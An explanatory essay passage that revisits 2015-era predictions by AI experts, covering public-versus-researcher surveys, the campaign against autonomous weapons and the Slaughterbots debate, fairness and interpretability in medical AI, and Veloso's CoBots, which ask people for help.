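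But the accounts didn't choose those papers at random. In the minority of pairs with review scores, conference reviewers had rated the shared and unshared papers about equally, so the accounts weren't simply picking what reviewers liked. They may still have been good at spotting papers that would soon excite other researchers.

### What researchers and the public disagree about

Hauert cared more about an informed public than about citations. The public and researchers disagree more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers, which suggests that fear in the media is not the main reason they differ.

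*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But the three harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the surveys covered different places and years, and only about 8% of the researchers invited took part.

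American figures are similar. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 56% of experts but 17% of adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and majorities worried more about too little regulation than too much. The groups differed on jobs, with 56% of the public highly concerned about losses compared with 25% of experts.

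The experts also disagree among themselves. In the American survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 46% of people who work on AI thought its present effect on society was negative, as did 83% of the public. Their sample was small (76 practitioners and 212 others) and recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, anyone campaigning to "speak more loudly" for the field, as Hauert put it, would have to decide which of these people to speak for.

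O'Donovan and colleagues agree with Hauert that the debate is one-sided. In an earlier account of the survey, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), they wrote that researchers' views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, though that share may well have risen since 2024. In 2015 Hauert wanted researchers who could stand up to Hawking and Musk, neither of them an AI researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, complain about technology leaders and prominent scientists, who are often experts themselves, so having more experts speak does not help if the same few get all the attention.

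### Hauert's later work, and whether experts are neutral

Hauert continued to give talks against hype. The abstract of *Beyond the Hype* (Hauert, 2017), for the February 2017 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes experts delivering "high-quality information" to the public. That July, in *Dehyping robotics* (Hauert, 2017), she wrote that researchers "also need to hear from the public" about the help people want and what worries them.

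Hauert had meanwhile served on a Royal Society working group on machine learning, which found that only 9% of people in Britain knew the term "machine learning". The group also heard that people worried about machines harming or replacing them and about who would share in the benefits. Hauert called these "real issues". That is a better position than the one in Nature, where the public mostly appears as an audience with the wrong ideas.

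One objection to both versions is that researchers who promote their own field are not neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Hauert's essay mixes informing people with persuading them. She complained that companies were lobbying regulators for commercial drones, and her remedy was to promote research too. She also says outreach brings in students and crowdfunding. Robohub offered to run organisations' communications, sold sponsorship of article series and, unlike a newspaper, let researchers control the stories about their own work.

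The articles may still be right. A robot's builder usually knows its limits better than a reporter does, and a news site that depends on clicks also has reasons to exaggerate. But someone without a stake still has to ask critical questions.

### What the professional societies did

The issue of autonomous weapons tested researchers' willingness to speak in public, and many of them argued against a possible source of their own funding. Russell wanted the professional societies to lead by holding debates at their meetings, having ethics committees study the arguments, publishing position papers and letting their members vote.

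The first debate took place before his essay appeared. In January 2015 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) invited Stephen Goose, director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, to debate Ron Arkin at its conference in Austin, Texas. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose (2015) argued for a ban and asked the association for a statement supporting it. He reminded the audience that the AAAI's charter promotes the "responsible use" of AI, and said this was not "a political issue to be avoided in the name of pure science". More than 270 scientists had already signed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's call for a ban.

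The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) printed Goose's and Arkin's arguments side by side in its magazine that December. The IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, did more toward the study Russell had asked for. In 2016 it set up an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. The initiative's draft guidelines included a chapter on weapons and recommended meaningful human control, but the draft carried a notice that it expressed the views of committee members, not the IEEE.

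None of the three societies seems to have taken an official position on a ban or asked its members to vote on one. With members in defence laboratories and in many of the countries negotiating in Geneva, they had obvious reasons for caution. It was still a missed opportunity for Russell. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations such as the AAAI came out near the top, at just over 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey.

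### The open letter and the researchers behind it

While the societies held back, individuals signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter repeated phrases from Russell's essay, called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and compared AI researchers with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers had signed by 2022. Hawking and Musk, the two commentators Hauert had wanted researchers to engage with, also signed.

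The researchers demanded "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. That is narrower than it sounds, because "offensive" leaves defensive weapons out of the ban, and "meaningful" was as vague here as in Geneva.

The signatories also appealed to the field's own interests, warning that AI weapons could cause a public backlash and deprive society of AI's benefits. Hauert had a similar worry about public fear, but she wanted to correct misunderstandings, while the signatories wanted to remove a cause of the fear.

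The letter stated that most AI researchers had no interest in building such weapons. It gave no evidence for this, but a later survey by Zhang and colleagues provided some. In the survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to build autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

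Only 17% of the researchers contacted answered any of the survey, and people with strong views may have been keener to reply. Threatening to resign is also easier in a questionnaire than at work. Still, in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Someone can also oppose work on these weapons without wanting a treaty now. About a week after the letter, Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) reported that Arkin was "not averse to a ban" but wanted more research first. No answer in the survey distinguishes his position from Russell's.

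### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the campaign released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute. It opens with a company chief on a stage, showing off a drone that fits in his palm. The drone finds a dummy's head and fires a small explosive charge into it. News reports then show swarms killing politicians and later students, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end, Russell repeats his point that the parts for such weapons already exist. The makers showed the film to diplomats in Geneva, and it had more than two million views online within weeks.

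Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called it propaganda in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He accepted that somebody could build such a drone, but objected to the rest of the story, in which governments mass-produce the drones, terrorists get hold of them in large numbers and nobody has a defence. He pointed out that defences can be as simple as wire netting. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists from making a few drones of their own.

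Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues at the institute replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that armies would buy these weapons in bulk for ordinary wars, and that the weapons would then spread as rifles have. They considered the existing defences against small drones inadequate and objected to asking whole populations to live behind wire. The war in Ukraine has since given each side some support, because armies there have used millions of drones but have also hung nets over roads to stop them.

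Hauert had asked experts to "drive a balanced discussion". If that means each expert should explain a technology's limits as well as its powers, *Slaughterbots* fails, because it leaves out every defence against the weapons and uses the science-fiction dread that she blamed on headline writers. The open letter does somewhat better, since it concedes that AI could make battlefields safer for people. But an expert who thinks a danger is serious can hardly be expected to sound undecided about it, and other experts' replies can also provide balance. By that standard, the exchange in IEEE Spectrum was what Hauert had hoped for, with informed people disagreeing in public about specific claims. Its weakness was that Scharre answered a film for the general public in a magazine for engineers. If success is measured in views, as Hauert proposed, the film did far better.

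## Altman on fair medical AI and Veloso on robots that ask for help

Russ Altman wrote about software that advises doctors, and Manuela Veloso wrote about robots that share an office building with people. Their forecasts are easier to check than Russell's because hospitals and companies now use much of what they describe.

Altman expected AI to combine medical records, genetic measurements and sensor readings that no doctor has time to read together. It could define new syndromes by grouping patients with similar data. This might split what doctors had thought was one disease or join what they had thought were two. AI could also match patients to the drugs most likely to help them. During a consultation, a doctor could pull up a "virtual cohort" of similar patients and see how they did on each treatment.

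New syndromes and virtual cohorts both exist in some form, though they have changed routine care less than Altman hoped. In 2018, a team led from Lund University in Sweden sorted nearly 9,000 newly diagnosed diabetes patients into five groups, one of them at unusually high risk of kidney disease, but most doctors still diagnose type 1 or type 2. In 2014, colleagues of Altman's at Stanford proposed a "green button" for finding similar patients, and they later offered doctors such searches as a consultation service. These comparisons can mislead because doctors choose treatments for reasons, so patients who look alike in the records but received different drugs may have differed in ways that nobody wrote down.

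Altman feared that medicine might become a two-tier system in which the poor go without advanced decision-support systems, and that clinicians might not be able to understand or explain the best systems' recommendations.

### Which hospitals have AI

A patient can lose out because the local hospital has no AI, or because its AI works badly for people like them. Altman's essay is mostly about the first problem. Buying more software would help with that, but it would also spread any bad model to more hospitals.

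According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. These models run inside the electronic record system and estimate, for example, a patient's risk of getting worse. Healthcare Dive reports that the office found them in 81% of urban hospitals, 56% of rural ones, and about half of government-designated "critical access" hospitals, which are small and remote. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports a wider gap between hospitals that belong to a larger group (86%) and independent ones (37%).

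There are two tiers, but they don't follow patients' ability to pay as closely as Altman feared. Much seems to depend on which record system a hospital has. 90% of the leading supplier's customers used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals, and most hospitals got their models from the supplier of their record system. Patients' income does play some part. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that, in a survey of 2,174 hospitals, those with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were somewhat less likely to adopt generative AI, the kind that writes text.

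Hospitals don't necessarily benefit from having a model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of the cases, so hospitals without it lost little.

Hospitals therefore need to test models on their own patients, and poorer hospitals are less likely to do so. A study of 2,425 hospitals, summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, found that 65% used predictive models in 2023, most often to forecast how inpatients would do. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with such models had tested their accuracy on local data and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done both. The government's figures for 2024 are higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but they seem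 to count any evaluation, not only tests on a hospital's own data. The gap in testing between richer and poorer hospitals is probably a more serious inequality than the one in Altman's essay, because an under-resourced hospital may use AI on its patients without checking it for accuracy or bias.

### Whose data the models learn from

Altman's essay seems to have drawn no direct published reply, and the most substantial follow-up on fairness is his own. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) looked at 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic deep-learning systems on American patients. For 56 of the studies, they could tell where at least one group of patients came from. California supplied patients to 22 of the 56, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14. Pennsylvania came next with five, and 34 states supplied none.

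Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), an article from the institute where Altman was an associate director, reports that 71% of the 56 studies used data from California, Massachusetts or New York. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. Texas, with 29 million people, appeared in one study, and Florida, with more than 21 million, in none.

Altman told the institute that geography "correlates to a zillion things relative to health", such as diet, weather and pollution. But he and his colleagues had not shown that any model worked worse in Florida, and he said researchers still had to find out whether removing the bias was worth a large investment. He was right to be cautious, because a broken wrist probably looks much the same on an X-ray in Miami as in Boston, but a model that predicts who will return to hospital could easily go wrong when used in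 a different place.

The team proposed a national effort to share data, with money for hospitals that had never contributed data. Sharing data would not remove every kind of bias. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed in Science that a program many hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its designers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, data from all fifty states would have contained the same error.

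Many researchers still don't report enough about their patients for anyone to judge whether medical AI is fair. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% didn't break down their patients by ethnicity and 31% didn't by gender. Among the American studies, the shares were 44% and 23%. Differences between countries are larger than any within the United States. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 review, found that 95.1% of patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none from low-income ones.

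### Explaining an output

To show what clinicians might lose, Altman contrasted Bayesian systems, whose workings are easy to present, with deep-learning networks. Suppose one in ten patients with a certain complaint has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A certain blood result is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and a certain symptom is three times as common. For a patient with both, a Bayesian system multiplies the odds by 6 and by 3, which gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

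The doctor can see what each finding contributed. If the symptom turns out to be a mistake in the notes, the odds go back to 6 to 9, or 40%. Multiplying like this is valid only if the blood result and the symptom occur independently, both in people with the disease and in people without it. Otherwise the system counts the same evidence twice. A deep network might also produce 67%, but it would get there by passing the data through millions of adjustable numbers, none of which stands for the blood result or the symptom.

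Altman predicted that most clinicians would refuse a complex recommendation without a clear explanation of how the system reached it. A trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023 points to the opposite problem. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an explanation.

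The researchers also built biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the clinicians accepted bad advice too readily, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

The trial used cases on a screen, with no real patient at risk, and tested only one kind of explanation, a heat map of the X-ray areas that most influenced the model. A heat map doesn't reveal that a model is overreacting to age, but a Bayesian breakdown would show the doctor an absurdly large multiplier for being over 80. Altman's contrast between the two kinds of system has therefore held up better than his prediction about clinicians.

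The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for explanations is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if the more accurate model is the one nobody can explain.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model doesn't help a patient until a clinician acts on its output. Clinicians may ignore or misuse a model they can't interpret, so a slightly less accurate but interpretable one could leave patients healthier. Hatherley and colleagues are also sceptical of explanations added afterwards, since these only approximate what the model did and give a doctor who disagrees with the model little reason to change their mind.

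London's comparison with aspirin is a good one, but it sets a high standard. Doctors trust aspirin because trials have measured what happens to people who take it, whereas developers often test medical AI only on old records. Gommers and colleagues provided better evidence with a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, publishing the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, AI marked suspicious spots and scored each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of the mammograms and two could read the riskiest.

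Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that it also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, which could be chance, and the trial didn't measure deaths. The AI marks spots on a mammogram without giving a reason, but a radiologist can look at them and disagree. The trial supports using AI that nobody can fully explain when a specialist can check its output, which is a narrower claim than London's.

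### Veloso's robots and when they ask

Veloso had a different answer to the limits of machines. She had them ask people for help, an approach she called symbiotic autonomy. Her team at Carnegie Mellon shared its building with four CoBots, or collaborative robots, which look rather like lecterns on wheels. They carried things, delivered messages and took visitors to meetings. They had no arms, so they asked people to open doors, pick up coffee and press lift buttons for them.

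The method goes back to *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010). The robot estimates its probability of succeeding at each action and asks for help if the probability is below a threshold. A robot without arms has no chance of opening a door, so it always asks for help with doors.

Navigation is less clear-cut. The robot keeps many guesses about where it is and updates them as it moves. It can check how widely the guesses are spread and whether they lead to different next moves. Halfway down a corridor, the spread may not matter because the robot should keep going whichever guess is right. Near a junction, it may need to turn under some guesses but not others.

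Rosenthal and colleagues tried several rules on an 818-metre route with twelve meetings. Without any help, the robot took 1,692 seconds. When it asked for help whenever the guesses were widely spread or disagreed, it asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds, because each question took about eight seconds. When it asked only if both were true, it asked eight questions and took 1,653 seconds. A gain of 39 seconds in nearly half an hour may be luck, but asking too often clearly slowed the robot. In a separate test with five real visitors, four thought the robot asked too many questions, though four would use it again.

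### Waiting at the lift or fetching someone

A robot at a lift also has to decide what to do if nobody is there. Suppose that trying to fetch a helper from an office takes 80 seconds and fails 30% of the time, and that the average wait for a passer-by is *w* seconds. If the robot waits at the lift only after a failed attempt, fetching takes 80 + 0.3*w* seconds on average. This is faster than simply waiting when 80 is less than 0.7*w*, or when *w* is more than about 114 seconds. If the average wait is five minutes, fetching takes 170 seconds on average, compared with 300 for waiting. If the average wait is one minute, fetching takes 98 seconds, compared with 60.

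This counts only the robot's time. If its designers decide that interrupting someone at work is as bad as a minute's delay, the 80 becomes 140 and the robot should fetch help only when the expected wait exceeds 200 seconds. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, put many such considerations into their formula, including the distance to each office, the chance that someone is in and willing, how recently and how often the robot has asked them, and the annoyance of walking to the lift only to find someone already there. Of the 50 people they had surveyed, most would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building.

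In practice the robot can't predict when the next person will come. Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a rule from the problem of whether to rent or buy skis, in which you rent until you have spent the price of a pair and then buy. The robot waits about as long as fetching would take, then goes to fetch someone. If fetching always took 80 seconds and never failed, the worst case would be 160 seconds, twice as long as going at once. In simulations, the rule halved the number of offices the robot disturbed, compared with always fetching, on a floor where someone reached the lift every five minutes, and cut it by a fifth where someone came every ten.

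People's curiosity about the robot made early results look better than they should. In the first real trial, the robot only waited for help. It finished 66 tasks on more than one floor with an average wait of one minute, because people were following it around. Once the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone.

### A thousand kilometres, and the lights

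The CoBots' long run is the best evidence that the approach works outside a demonstration. Biswas and Veloso (2016) report in *The 1,000-km Challenge* that the four robots covered 1,006.1 kilometres in 3,199 deployments between May 2011 and November 2014, mostly without anyone watching them. They followed the same paths so exactly that they wore tracks in the carpet. In about 94% of deployments, no operator had to correct a robot's position.

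That figure covers only robots that got lost. It leaves out the people who pressed lift buttons for the robots, which could not have changed floors without them. A robot that waited more than five minutes for help at a lift emailed the researchers. Once, an occupant who disliked the noise blocked the corridor with cardboard boxes, and the team learned by email that the robot had stopped. The team then made the robots slow down outside that office.

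Veloso's essay also suggested that lights could show what a robot is doing. Baraka and Veloso (2020), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, first asked 38 people with experience in robotics, design or engineering to choose the signals. They preferred a slow blue pulse for a robot waiting for help, a red one for a blocked robot and a progress bar for a task under way. In an online test, 42 other people watched videos and picked one of four explanations for the robot's behaviour. Those who saw the lights were right 75.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those who saw the same scenes without lights.

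The researchers then left a CoBot by a lift with a request for help on its screen. Of the passers-by, 17 of 30 pressed the button when the lights were on, and 7 of 30 did when they were off. But most of the difference came from one floor, where 7 of 10 pressed it with the lights on and 1 of 10 with them off. On another floor, the counts were 4 and 3. The lights may also have worked by attracting attention rather than by explaining anything, though the robot would still get help.

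A robot can't use lights to answer a question such as "Why are you late?", which was on the slides of a talk by Veloso (2017). Her group was working on robots that turn their logs into spoken accounts, with more or less detail depending on who asks. Explaining a robot's route is a simpler version of the problem that worried Altman, because the route has steps to recount, unlike a deep network's diagnosis.

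### Robots that rely on people now

There is little direct response to Veloso's essay either, but roboticists have drawn on the CoBot papers. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019), which Baraka co-wrote, uses the CoBots as its example of symbiotic design. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) builds on Rosenthal's work with a more general method for finding a person and bringing them to where the robot needs help.

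The basic rule is still in use. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes robots that compute a confidence score and ask for help when it is low, and more sophisticated ones that work out what is ambiguous and ask about that. In a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes several actions and scores each one, and the robot discards those below a cut-off that the researchers set using earlier examples. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If two are left, such as picking up the metal bowl or the plastic one, it asks which the person meant.

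Judging how often to ask is still difficult. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, start from the same trade-off as the CoBots. Too many requests annoy people, and too few leave the work undone. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026) has robots learn the timing. People's opinions are an unreliable guide to that timing. In the user study for *VADER* (2024), participants rated a robot that asked for help lower on asking promptly than one that never asked.

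Veloso wrote that robots "may always" have limits, a claim no evidence could refute. The CoBots' particular limits have turned out to be less permanent. Relay, a hotel delivery robot that Savioke introduced in 2014, had no arms either, but it called the lift wirelessly. Better software also raised the distance CoBots travelled between corrections from 4.8 to 8.1 kilometres.

Veloso also forecast that robots would complement people and not supplant them. Driverless taxis show that a robot can do both. When one of Waymo's cars meets a situation its software can't resolve, it can contact a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. The car depends on people, as Veloso expected, but it has still replaced a driver, and one remote worker can help many cars.

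When many robots share human helpers, requests can arrive faster than people can answer them, a problem the CoBots hardly had. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first asked a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Rosenthal and Veloso's formula chooses the best helper for one robot and doesn't account for hundreds of others requesting the same person.

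The company 1X took the idea of robots getting human help further with its humanoid home robot, Neo. When it began selling Neo in October 2025, it planned for employees in virtual-reality headsets to operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do alone. These operators see the inside of a customer's home, while a person who presses a lift button for a CoBot sees only a corridor. 1X also wants to use the sessions to train Neo to eventually do the chores without an operator, whereas people who pressed the button for a CoBot in Veloso's building could expect it to ask again the next time.
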